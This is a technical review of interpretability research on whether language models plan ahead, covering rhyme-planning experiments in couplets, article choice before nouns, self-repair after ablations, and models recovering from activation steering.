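In the run where the model could not read the last word, the second line still rhymed, with nothing inserted at the newline. Information about that word presumably reached the newline before the block took effect, because otherwise the rhyme would have been lost to every later token. The model can therefore rely on what the newline ordinarily contains to produce the rhyme.

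When later tokens could not use the newline instead, the model used the last word to rhyme. The newline is therefore not necessary for a good rhyme, even though patching it overrides the last word two times in three. Both results make sense if later tokens normally take the rhyme mainly from the newline but can use the last word when the newline is unavailable.

Maar and colleagues also measured how well the second line leads up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, asked the model to fill in the missing word, and counted how often it restored the original rhyme. Scores were highest when the model had been able to read both positions while writing the line. This suggests that the two positions together shape the line more than either does alone, even when one is enough for the model to produce the rhyming word.

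### Small models and a corrected result

In April 2026 Jacopin reported replicating the Claude position sweep in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts were four-line poems that stop just before the final rhyme. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" words and injected one for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.457. In Gemma, the effect peaked at the final position for 95 of 136 combinations of prompt and replacement rhyme.

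The paper called this position the planning site, as Lindsey and colleagues had called the newline. But at the final token of the prompt, the model is about to write the rhyming word, so a push towards "around" would work just as well in a model that had planned nothing. In July 2026, after peer review and further experiments, Jacopin corrected the paper to state that the effective site was the final prompt token and that the newline has no causal effect in these models. The paper had replicated the finding of a single effective position, but not its location.

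The difference from Claude may come partly from how Jacopin picked features. He chose them by the words they promote in the output, so they work best right before the output. Activating a feature that pushes the model to write "around" immediately is a poor way to make it, at the newline, plan to write "around" six words later. The "green" feature of Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, is active wherever a text mentions green, and in Claude it had no effect at the end of the line.

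That is nearly what happened when Jacopin tried it in the follow-up of September 2026. The prompt ended at the newline, and the model wrote the whole fourth line. With the edit at the newline, Gemma 2 2B opened the line with the injected word in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the injected word and still ends on the rhyme the poem called for. Across four model-transcoder pairings, the injected word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. The rhyme did not reliably shift in any of the four pairings.

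Jacopin also looked for signs of a plan at the newline in the unedited models. Features that promote the coming rhyme were rarer at newlines than in the middle of a line, the opposite of what would be expected if the newline were a planning site. In Gemma they made up 0% of the active features at newlines and 0.28% at the comparison tokens, and in Llama 1.02% and 2.06%. This count would miss a plan that the transcoders cannot represent. The whole-state patch from the previous section does not rely on features, and it produced the new rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the patch. The newline states of the two poems had a cosine similarity of 0.925 (1 means the same direction), so they contained some information about the preceding word, but Gemma 2 2B made no detectable use of it for the rhyme.

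These results agree with Ma and Rui's figures for small models, but the two seem to conflict on the smallest Llama model. In that model, Jacopin's sweep had no strong effect before the end of the prompt, while Ma and Rui redirected 59% of endings by patching the last word of the first line. The prompts differ, but I doubt this is the main reason for the conflict.

The kind of edit probably matters more. The sweep inserted a word for the model to write, whereas the patch inserted a different source word along with its sound. The computation at later tokens could use the rhyme sound from the end of the first line without using a planned word inserted there.

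### Why steering failed in one study and worked in another

Before turning to transcoder features, Jacopin tried six other ways of redirecting the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, and all failed. One steered with mean differences between rhyme groups, much like the method of Maar and colleagues. It never hit the target in 2,520 attempts across 120 pairs of groups and seven strengths. Another replaced the state at the final prompt token with one from a different poem. This sharply cut the score of the model's top-scoring word but did not make the target word score highest. The April version of the paper concluded that the planning circuit was invisible without a transcoder. But Maar and colleagues steered the rhyme with mean differences in every model they tried, the smallest of which had 1 billion parameters.

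The two studies measured success differently. Jacopin counted a hit only if the target became the most probable next word, while Maar and colleagues sampled 50 lines per prompt and accepted any word from the target family. Jacopin blames the strict criterion and the failure to suppress the old rhyme while adding the new one. The position of the edit probably matters too. Maar and colleagues changed the source word before the model had written any of the second line. An edit at the final prompt token leaves the source word unchanged, so the remaining layers can still read the old rhyme from it. The July correction therefore limits the claim about transcoders to the six methods tested.

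Jacopin later ran a version of the steering experiment using Maar and colleagues' prompts. The share of lines that rhymed fell from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B and rose by 20 points in Gemma 2 2B. This is a weaker test than the original because it measures whether the model still rhymes, not whether it switches to the intended rhyme. Jacopin also applied the vector at the last token of the prompt, about 80% of the way through the layers. Maar and colleagues had searched for the best layer and position, which was usually an early layer at the last word.

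### Does reliance on the source word mean recomputation?

Ma and Rui conclude that every model except Gemma-3-27B conditions on the rhyme word throughout generation. Their patching results, including Qwen3-32B's 76%, do not establish that those models recompute their plan at each token. A patched state at "fright" stays in the key-value cache for the whole second line, so attending to it once, just before the last word, would produce the new rhyme as reliably as attending to it at every token.

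The simpler reading is that the model stores the sound as a constraint at the source word and retrieves it when a rhyme is due, as Hanna and Ameisen found in the larger of the Qwen3 models they studied, which go up to 14 billion parameters. Recomputation would also require the model to work out a particular word, such as "night", from the first line at each of several tokens in the middle of the rhyming line. Patching the source word and counting the rhymes at the end can't show whether this happens.

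The source word could hold a stored plan if, by the deeper layers, the position of "fright" already contained "night" as a likely ending for later tokens to read. The high rates for late patches in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are compatible with this, since they show that later tokens read from deep layers of that position. But a deep hidden state can still contain the identity and sound of "fright" itself, so the rates are equally compatible with the position holding only a rhyme constraint.

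One could test whether the position holds only a sound or a planned word by replacing the state at the source word with one from a word that has the same sound, for example replacing the state at "fright" with one from "light". If the position holds only a sound, the ending should change little, apart from any effect of the new meaning. If it holds a planned word, the ending should shift towards what the "light" prompt favours. The "night" and "light" experiment applies this idea to the newline, but none of these studies applies it to the source word.

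### Could the source word be hiding a plan at the newline?

In nearly all the newline experiments, later tokens could still read the old rhyme from the source word. Maar and colleagues suspected that this weakened their newline steering, and it might hide even more of the newline's contribution in other models.

If the two positions' influences add together, as in the two-route example, the hidden part must be small, because sampling would have revealed a large one. Ma and Rui's 100 samples per model are consistent with a rate of up to 5% in Qwen3-32B and 7% in Llama-3.1-70B. Jacopin's larger experiment puts the maximum lower still in Gemma 2 2B.

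The influences may not be additive, though. Attention heads might read the rhyme from the source word when it is available and from the newline only when it is not. Patching the newline would then have no effect, even though the newline held a usable copy. Repeating the blocking test that Maar and colleagues ran on Gemma3 27B would check this. The test lets the newline read the source word, stops the second line from reading it, and measures whether the model still rhymes. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are the obvious models to try, because probes find the rhyme at the newline in both. If they still rhymed, the newline would be a working backup that patching had missed. Otherwise, the newline would hold information that later tokens could not use.

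## When do later tokens use the planned word?

When an edit to a couplet's first line changes the rhyme, the model may have built the whole second line around the new rhyme, or it may have used the rhyme only when choosing the last word. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen3 models retrieve the rhyme late and prepare little for it. Maar and colleagues conclude that the rhyme shapes the words before it in all 23 models they tested, including some of the same Qwen3 models.

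### How Qwen3 fetches a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3-32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then had models of several sizes complete the couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page". For up to 100 successful couplets per model, they then traced which transcoder features contributed to the rhyming word.

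The "stayed" and "laid" couplet, whose second line is "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", is typical of the larger models. At the end of its first line, the features that matter either mark the end of a line of verse or represent the sound "-ayed". About halfway through the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active. Certain attention heads then attend back to the end of the first line because of the end-of-line features there, and the sound they retrieve stays active until the model writes "laid".

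To test these steps, Hanna and Ameisen used couplets that the models had already rhymed, so accuracy started at 100%. They multiplied the end-of-line features at the end of the first line by −5, and accuracy fell below 20% in every model larger than 0.6B, though the new lines were still fluent. This edit did not target the rhyme sound itself, so the models probably could no longer retrieve it at later tokens. Reversing the near-end features throughout the second line reduced accuracy similarly.

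Boosting the near-end features fivefold from early in the line made the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". These features, which are by definition most active two to four tokens before a line break, can therefore trigger retrieval of the rhyme. Because the boost was persistent, the experiment can't establish when the models would normally retrieve it.

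Hanna and Ameisen also picked the five heads in each model whose attention to the first line depended most on the near-end features, and diverted that attention to the start of the text. Accuracy dropped far below 100%, but it stayed 20 to 30% higher than after reversing the features. Other heads presumably carry some of the information about the sound too.

### Do the words before the rhyme lead up to it?

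Hanna and Ameisen edited the sound features at the end of the first line to swap one rhyme for another. They multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and set the new rhyme's features to seven times their usual activity. In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of the second lines then ended in the new rhyme, or up to 60% if shared vowels also count as a match. The features at the end of the first line therefore affect how the second line ends, which is forward planning in the loose sense.

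If the models also planned backward, the words before the rhyme should suit the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each original line and each steered line, then had the models fill it in while being steered towards the new rhyme. The steered lines should have been easier to complete with that rhyme, but the models did about equally well on both kinds of line. With the steering switched off, they completed the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the new wording did little to rule out that rhyme.

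The edit changed the wording. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the original sooner than ordinary randomly sampled lines did. The early words may depend on the rhyme, or such a strong edit may simply disturb them. An equally strong edit to random features would help distinguish these explanations.

In a minority of couplets, the 14B model's circuits included a feature for a specific word that was active a little before the word itself, such as one for "night" before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in fragments of children's stories, where no rhyme was due. In one story, a girl who had started to follow a cat instead "saw a cat in the night". Only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the boosted word, made sense and had adapted the words before it, and no smaller model did better. So the model seems able to plan a short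 phrase around a word, but it rarely does this in couplets.

### Regenerating the last word without the first line

Maar and colleagues looked for backward planning in all their models with the fill-in test from their attention-blocking experiment, in which an unsteered model fills in the last word of the second line without seeing the first. One second line, written to rhyme with "brick", is "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model fills in an "-ick" word more often than chance, the rest of the line must favour that ending. They estimated chance from how often words from the other rhyme families appeared, and every model scored above it.

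That result could come from the couplet's topic instead of a plan. A first line about the night makes a second line about stars more likely, and "bright" then fits whether or not the model planned to rhyme. The steered version is stronger evidence of a plan, because the first line stays the same while the target rhyme changes. Lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines did to the original one. The first line's topic can't explain this, although the steering vector may carry some meaning that words in a rhyme family share.

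Maar and colleagues also looked for the point in the line where steering starts to matter. They fed the model a second line it had written without steering, once with the steering vector at the end of the first line and once without it, and compared its predictions at every token. One measure was whether the most probable next token changed. The other was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the unsteered distribution *P* and the steered one *Q*:

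$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical, and values above 1 counted as high. Because both runs contain the same words, any difference must have come through hidden states.

In one example, steering Gemma3 27B from an "-ee" rhyme to "-ight" changed the most probable next token after the first word, "Now", from "it" to "all". The divergence was still below 1 at that point and rose above 1 at a comma later in the line. Larger and instruction-tuned models generally showed more of these differences, but model size had much less effect on how early the differences began.

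### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

Maar and colleagues identified some of the components that read the rhyme in the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B. They steered at the newline in layer 27 and examined positions around the middle of the second line where the steered and unsteered continuations diverge. Two attention heads stood out, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31. At every token of the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline after it.

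To measure how much these heads contribute, Maar and colleagues ran the model without steering but replaced the two heads' outputs with those from a steered run, only at the token where the steered and unsteered continuations diverge. The scores below are the logit (the model's raw score before it computes probabilities) of the steered continuation's first token minus the logit of the unsteered continuation's first token.

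| Line so far | Steered ending | Unsteered ending | Effect recovered | Unsteered score | Heads patched | Fully steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And stood for years, enduring" | "sun and rain" | "every trick" | 89% | −2.60 | 4.61 | 5.48 |
| "Now he's laid upon the floor," | "quite sick" | "in vain" | 59% | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 |
| "Soaring above" | "bathed in golden light" | "where true joy will sing" | 93% | −14.50 | 2.06 | 3.39 |
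| "Echoing whispers of legends, though the" | "ages they sing" | "day and the night" | 66% | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 |

In the first three couplets, the two heads are enough to make the steered continuation the most likely. In the fourth, they close most of the gap, but the original continuation remains more likely. Maar and colleagues chose these four places because the steering mattered there, so the percentages don't describe a typical token. The heads attend to the same two places at most tokens in the line, but they contribute much to the next word at only a few, usually towards the end.

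The first couplet may show backward planning inside a model. After "enduring", the heads supply information about the "-ain" rhyme, and the MLPs in layers 30 to 39 turn it into a preference for "sun". "Sun" does not fit the rhyme, but it sets up "and rain", which does. The steering vector represented a whole rhyme family, so it did not select "rain". The model selected a word either at the newline, in the two layers between the edit and the first of these heads, or at "enduring". In the second case, the newline would hold only a rhyme constraint, and the plan for "rain" would begin only three words before the rhyme.

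### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Maar and colleagues say a model is planning backward when it uses the planned content to generate the words leading up to it. They call the planning successful if those words make the goal more likely. Hanna and Ameisen require the words to suit the goal from the start. Their finding that the edit changes the early words doesn't meet this stricter definition, though it might count as backward planning under Maar and colleagues' definition.

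The tests differ more. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, and based on the circuit they found, this should hide a modest amount of preparation. A Qwen3 model can retrieve the new rhyme at the last word and find something that fits, so it may do equally well whether or not the line prepared for that rhyme. The test also seems to include lines where the steering failed. If only 40% of steered lines ended in the new rhyme, many of the others probably never prepared for it, and including them makes any difference smaller.

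Maar and colleagues remove the first line, which prevents this late fetch and makes their test more sensitive. But a line can pass the test with only a few words of preparation. "Sun and" strongly suggests "rain" even if everything before it was written with no ending in mind. A high regeneration rate therefore cannot show whether the model planned the rhyme from the line's first word or began preparing for it two words before the end.

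The edits were also different. Hanna and Ameisen searched for sound features with a rule that they say finds only a moderate share of them, so their edit may have left some of the old rhyme in place. A mean-difference vector includes everything that separates the two groups of lines, even if no transcoder feature represents it. It may change more of what shapes the line, but it is less clear what it changes.

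Differences between models explain less of the disagreement. Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B use the newline, unlike Qwen3 models, and Maar and colleagues ask whether this extra step contributes to better planning. But they also found above-chance regeneration in Qwen3. I think Qwen3 most likely prepares for its rhymes over the last few words, which the regeneration test detects and the other test misses. Hanna and Ameisen's results for 8B and 14B do slightly favor backward planning. Running the regeneration test on their steered lines, and recording how many words before the rhyme it still succeeds, would do much to settle the dispute.

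### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Backward planning is easier to demonstrate when it involves a single word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen tested 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", while the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct.

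In the 14B model, features for "accountant" are active at the token "is" and strengthen other features that promote "an". Setting the noun features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five corrected many of the errors, including in the 4B and 8B models, while boosting random features did not help.

The "accountant" features raise the score of "an" largely through later features that select the article, rather than directly as a learned association. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. They also argue that the model is not just treating "an accountant" as one long word, because models make the same kind of choice before "is 1 dog left", which is hard to see as a single word. Small models sometimes represent the number and still write "there are 1 dog", so a model may not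 use the later word even when it is available.

In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) found the same mechanism in three other models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map from the state that predicts the article to the state that predicts the word after it. In late layers, the five most probable words under this map included the actual next word about 90% of the time. They also found a direction in the models' word embeddings (the input vectors for each token) that separates words starting with a vowel sound from other words. It works even for "hour" and "university", whose first letters suggest the wrong sound.

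Mapping this direction back to the earlier state and changing its value there flipped the article in 84 to 90% of cases at the best layer. The figure for Llama-3.3-70B was 86%, and similar edits flipped 75% of articles in French models and 66% in Italian models. The prediction of the noun appears at an earlier layer than the one where the edit works, as expected if the model first predicts the noun and then uses its sound to choose the article.

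These small models seem to do what Hanna and Ameisen found reliable only at 14B parameters. The results probably differ mainly because Kim and Lee kept only examples in which the model's top choices matched both the article and the next word. They studied how the models work when they succeed, without measuring how often that happens.

The article case is limited as evidence about storage because the noun features are active on "is", the same position from which the model predicts the article. The model can therefore choose "an" without passing information about the noun to a later token. The next position could then read "accountant" from "is" or derive it again from "financial records". When Hanna and Ameisen forced the wrong article, even the best models wrote the expected noun only 30 to 40% of the time, compared with over 80% after the right article for models above 4B parameters. The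 written article therefore affects the noun, but when a model still writes the expected noun, it could be using either a stored plan or a recomputed one.

### Editing the end of a question

Maar and colleagues tested the articles "a" and "an" over a slightly longer distance. They paired nouns such as "eye" and "heart", wrote questions that suggest one or the other, and steered at a single token at the end of the question. The prompt then continues with a new line and the word "Answer:", so several tokens separate the steered token from the article.

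In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that starts with a consonant made "an" less frequent and "a" more frequent. The target noun also appeared more often, but on questions with an obvious answer, steering recovered only a fraction of its normal frequency, possibly because information about the answer is spread over several tokens of the question.

The edit might also change what the question appears to be about. A vector built from questions about hearts and questions about eyes could represent blood and pumping instead of the answer "heart", and the model could then work out the answer at "Answer:". In that case, the edit would change a clue to the answer stored at the end of the question, similar to the rhyme sound stored at the end of a first line.

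A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B tested whether steering changes only the first word of the answer, with the rest following from the text. Its questions resemble "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer begins "Now there". For this question, steering at the question mark made the model continue with "is" in 93% of samples and write "1" in 58%, although the right answer is 3. When the researchers instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the written verb alone did not cause the wrong number.

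Across the ten test questions with the answer 3, however, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time, and nearly all of those cases seem to come from the keys question. Steering in the opposite direction changed "is" to "are" in 53% of samples but never changed the answer to 3. So steering can change the verb alone, and the evidence that a planned number controls both words comes largely from one question. The rhyme-reading heads in Gemma2 9B contribute little to question answering, so even within one model, rhyming and question answering use different circuits.

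### Separating planning from improvisation

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tried to define a general test for planning. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it meets two conditions. First, the later token must be among the ten tokens in the output vocabulary that the feature's direction promotes most. Second, subtracting the feature at an early position and letting the model continue must change the next token, change at least one token between that and the later token, and make the later token disappear. If a feature promotes the later token but affects it only at the last step before the model writes it, they call this improvisation.

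When given the carrot couplet, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions at any point in the line. Some features that contributed to "habit" responded to fragments of sound, and others responded to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features for the word itself mattered only at the last token. Jacopin, whose newline edits covered 8,640 written lines, also concluded that small models choose the rhyme only at the last step.

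The term "improvisation" may suggest more spontaneity than these results support. A model that stored the rhyme sound and retrieved it late, as Qwen3 does, would also count as improvising, because a feature for the sound "-abit" would not promote any particular future word strongly enough to meet the first condition.

Nainani and colleagues took 60 short programming problems that the model solves. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. The base model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures were spread at random over the 24 problems, all six would be on planned problems about once in 80 times. But the planned problems may be harder. The base model also planned in many of these cases, sometimes for the wrong token. On one problem, suppressing a competing feature for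 a minus sign led it to the correct formula. The researchers therefore suggest that instruction tuning refines planning instead of creating it.

I am less sure that all 13 cases are planning. In one, the model sorts a list by the second element of each item, which requires writing "1" later in the line. Suppressing a feature that promotes "1" makes the model close the bracket instead of writing a comma. The "1" then disappears, but this could be a text-carried effect, because a closed bracket leaves no place for it. The change from a comma to a bracket is better evidence of planning, because it shows that a feature associated with "1" influences a token that comes before the "1".

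Another case looks like a false positive. The task is to find the *n*th tetrahedral number, and the supposed plan is for the "2" in the formula. The earliest feature labeled as planning is at the word "find", in the first layer. The hidden state there cannot depend on "tetrahedral", which comes later, so the feature can't be a plan for that formula, although suppressing it may well spoil the program. The test can therefore label a feature as planning when it only has an early effect and happens to promote the right digit.

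### Which cases involve a word chosen early?

Claude 3.5 Haiku is still the only model with good evidence that it holds a particular word at the newline and uses it throughout the next line. The "accountant" features also represent a particular word, but only one token before the model writes it, and at the same position where the model chooses the article.

In the Qwen3 couplets, the model mostly retrieves the rhyme sound late. The sound stays at the end of the first line, and the model chooses a word when it nears the end of the second, occasionally planning a short phrase such as "in the night" around it. Ma and Rui replaced the states at individual tokens among the first few after the newline, at every layer, and this never produced the new rhyme in any of their 14 models. Later tokens therefore do not depend on any one of those tokens for the rhyme. Those tokens could all hold copies,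 but a simpler explanation is that later tokens get the rhyme from the line break or the word before it.

Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B are harder to classify. They use the rhyme before the last word rather than only fetching it at the end, but most of what researchers have moved between positions is a rhyme family. If the model turns "-ain" into "rain" at "enduring", it forms the plan for that word there, from an earlier constraint. To check, one could look for a representation of "rain" at "enduring" and remove it. If "sun" then lost its lead while the newline's representation stayed unchanged, the model would have been planning, partway through the line, for a specific word. Blocking attention from "enduring" to the newline and to the last word of the first line, one at a time, would then show which of them supplied the information.

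## Why do some edited plans revert to their original content?

An edit can change a model's plan yet leave the finished text much the same, because the model restores what the edit removed. Suppose a researcher changes the planned word from "rabbit" to "habit" at the newline after layer 20. If layer 25 pushes the newline's hidden state back towards "rabbit", the edit is undone within a single forward pass, and little information about "habit" remains there for later tokens to use. The plan can also revert while the newline still encodes "habit", if a later token, such as "starving", derives "rabbit" again from the first line.

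Reversal across layers can happen at one position, so it is weak evidence about whether a model stores its plans. Reversal across tokens is more informative, because the later tokens must have got the original content from somewhere other than the edited state. Both differ from the earlier two-route example, where an edit failed because the old content bypassed it and nothing had to be restored.

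### Compensation in later layers

Researchers discovered this kind of compensation, which they call self-repair, when they deleted parts of a model and its behaviour partly survived. In GPT-2 Small, certain attention heads copy a person's name to the output when a sentence calls for it. When Wang and colleagues (2023) disabled those heads, a backup head did some of the copying, and heads that normally make the right name less likely had a weaker effect. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

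Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed part of self-repair to layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state, so when one contribution is removed, the others count for more. They attributed another part to a few neurons in late layers that counteract an earlier attention head, and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

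Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to step in after a deletion were offsetting the deleted component before it, and that the deletion only removes what they were offsetting.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons that account for 53% to 57% of the verdict, measured by the gap between the scores for "true" and "false". They then varied the signal in those neurons. If a core neuron's activation is *a*(*x*) on a statement and *a*(*x*′) on its partner, with midpoint *m* and difference Δ = *a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*), they set it to

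$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

The dose λ is 1 in the unedited model. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the partner. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues picked another direction *r* later in the network, swapped its activation for the one it has on the partner statement, and recorded how much the gap in favour of the right verdict shrank. This is the contribution of *r*, and it followed a nearly straight line:

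$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here own is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core neurons. The slope γ measures how strongly the core's signal acts through *r*, and in which direction. Take own = 0.5 and γ = −1:

| Core neuron | λ | Contribution of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Signal removed | 0 | 0.5 |
| Signal reversed | −1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |

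In the unedited model, *r* works against the right verdict, but it supports that verdict once the core's signal is removed. Own and γ are the same in every row, so the component is not switching on to make up for a loss, although comparing only the first two rows would suggest that it is. If the core neuron adds 3λ to the gap directly and the contributions simply add up, removing its signal lowers the gap by 2 points instead of 3, which makes the neuron look less important than it is.

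Measurements at only two doses cannot distinguish a response that changes steadily with dose from a switch that turns on at some threshold. At λ = 0.5, the line predicts that *r* contributes 0, but if a switch had not yet turned on, the contribution would still be −0.5. Ahmad and colleagues therefore fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the range over which a direction's contribution varied.

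Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, which counteract the core's signal, and positive in 16, which reinforce it. Of the remaining 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. Rescaling by layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases checked. In the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested also showed this linear relationship, and all seven counteracted the signal.

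### What a deletion does to the signal

The dose scale also shows a problem with deleting a neuron the usual way, by setting its activation to zero. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2, so zero corresponds to a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past a full reversal. On the false statement, zero is in the same direction from the midpoint as the original activation but twice as far, so the dose is +2 and the deletion strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. Replacing the activation with its average over many statements gives a dose close to 0 overall, but the dose can still be far off for a pair whose two activations are nearly equal. The amount of self-repair a researcher measures therefore depends partly on a dose the researcher did not choose.

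The evidence for a standing counterweight is good in this task, but it does not rule out switches. The lines are averages over roughly 500 to 600 pairs of statements per model, so they could slope smoothly even if a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the size of a slope correlates with how closely the weights of *r* align with the core neuron's output (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This suggests a fixed connection, although the same alignment predicts the contribution of *r* in the unedited model about equally well.

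The researchers tested one task and read the verdict at a single token. The response is linear only for doses between −1 and 1, and it levels off beyond a full reversal. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 reinforcing directions does not describe the whole network, since the researchers picked directions whose output weights favour or suppress words to do with truth and falsity.

Other work identifies backup components but doesn't settle how they respond. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for attention heads whose effect grows after the main heads are deleted. To check that such a head compensates, it compares performance after deleting the main heads with performance when the candidate head is also frozen. In 11 of 12 test cases, freezing a head tended to do more damage if its effect had grown more. This test can't distinguish a counterweight with a fixed slope from a true backup that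 had been idle, because both would pass.

### Small edits to facts and rhymes

Later layers can also absorb an edit that adds content instead of deleting it. Jacopin steered factual recall in small models by adding the difference between the hidden states of two prompts, such as one about France and one about Germany. A large enough push could change the answer from "Paris" to "Berlin". When the push was smaller than about 1.2 times that difference, the hidden state returned to its original course within one or two layers. Jacopin reports absorption of 81% in Llama 3.2 1B and 92% in Gemma 2 2B.

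Edits to rhyme features shifted the model's attention roughly in proportion to their strength, with no such threshold, until the effect levelled off at a strength of about 15. Jacopin takes this as a sign that facts and rhymes rely on different kinds of computation.

The fact and rhyme experiments used different edits and measurements, so their results are not directly comparable. For facts, Jacopin measured whether the hidden state moved back after a mean-difference edit. The rhyme experiment suppressed some transcoder features while adding another, and measured how attention weights changed. Those weights can change in proportion to a weak edit even if the edit never changes the word the model writes. A fair test would apply the same kind of edit to both tasks and track the hidden state in both.

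Jacopin also tested whether late layers could correct a choice the model had already made. With the "around" edit to the "hidden passage" poem still in place, Jacopin added a feature for "back" in the last three layers of Gemma 2 2B, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose from 0.457 to 0.509, while that of "back" stayed near 0.00001. An attention head in layer 21, which Jacopin credits with carrying the choice to the output, did not react.

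That last result was guaranteed, because the new feature entered at layers 23 to 25 of the same position, after layer 21 had already been computed. The probabilities are better evidence, but they come from one poem and one pair of words. They were also measured with two opposing artificial edits active at once, so they don't show whether the model would have corrected "around" by itself.

An edit may also have no effect because it comes too late for the model to use it. When Jacopin swapped the hidden states of a fact's subject in the first four of Llama 3.2 1B's 16 layers, 22.5% of predictions changed. When the swap was in the last four layers, none of 596 predictions changed. By then, the model had probably already copied the relevant information from the subject to later tokens. This shouldn't count as self-repair, because nothing had to undo the edit.

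### Do later layers undo a change of rhyme?

Most of the evidence on reversal across layers concerns names, facts and true-or-false verdicts, not plans. Ma and Rui's patching experiments on couplets allow a rough check for plans. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline after every layer hardly changed the rhyme. Self-repair at the newline cannot explain this, because the next patch would have overwritten any repair.

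In Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline at layer 33 alone worked almost as well as patching it at every layer, so the layers above 33 undid little of the new rhyme at that position. Those layers could still have offset the rhyme at the final token, after it was copied there from the newline, and patching the newline would not prevent that.

If the old rhyme returned at the newline, an attention head might have fetched it again from the source word, or a local mechanism might have offset the edit. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which deals with recovery from corrupted inputs, describes a test for dependence on attention. For chosen heads in one layer, the test replaces the normal attention pattern with equal attention to all positions so far. The heads still run, but they can no longer pick out a particular word. If doing this to the heads above an edit stopped the old rhyme from returning,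 they had probably been fetching it from the first line.

### Returning to the question while steering continues

The best evidence of reversal across tokens comes from a task that doesn't involve rhyming. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability. They added a feature for something unrelated to the model's activations at every token of the answer. They set each feature's strength so that a typical first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance, as judged by another model.

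In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then interrupted itself with "Wait, I made a mistake!" The steering stayed on, but the second attempt was mostly about probability and scored 75, compared with 0 for the first, although it also brought in a law of optics.

Such restarts occurred in 7.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's 4,877 responses. In 3.8% of all responses, the last attempt was also better than the first. None of the other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, reached 1%. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 trials. When McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B with directions built from Wikipedia text instead of features, the figure was 3.6%, so the result does not depend on one way of choosing the direction.

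Reversal is therefore uncommon even in the model that shows it most. But the measure counts only restarts the model puts into words, so it misses responses that drift back without comment. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader measure but dropped it because the judge scored gradual shifts far higher than human raters did. Restarts were most frequent when the steering was just below the tuned strength. Stronger steering made the text repetitive or incoherent before the model could recover.

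A persistent edit of this kind never expires, so if the original topic returns, something else must have outweighed the edit. The obvious candidates are the question, which remains in the context, and the off-topic words, which no longer fit the question.

### Can the written text account for the return?

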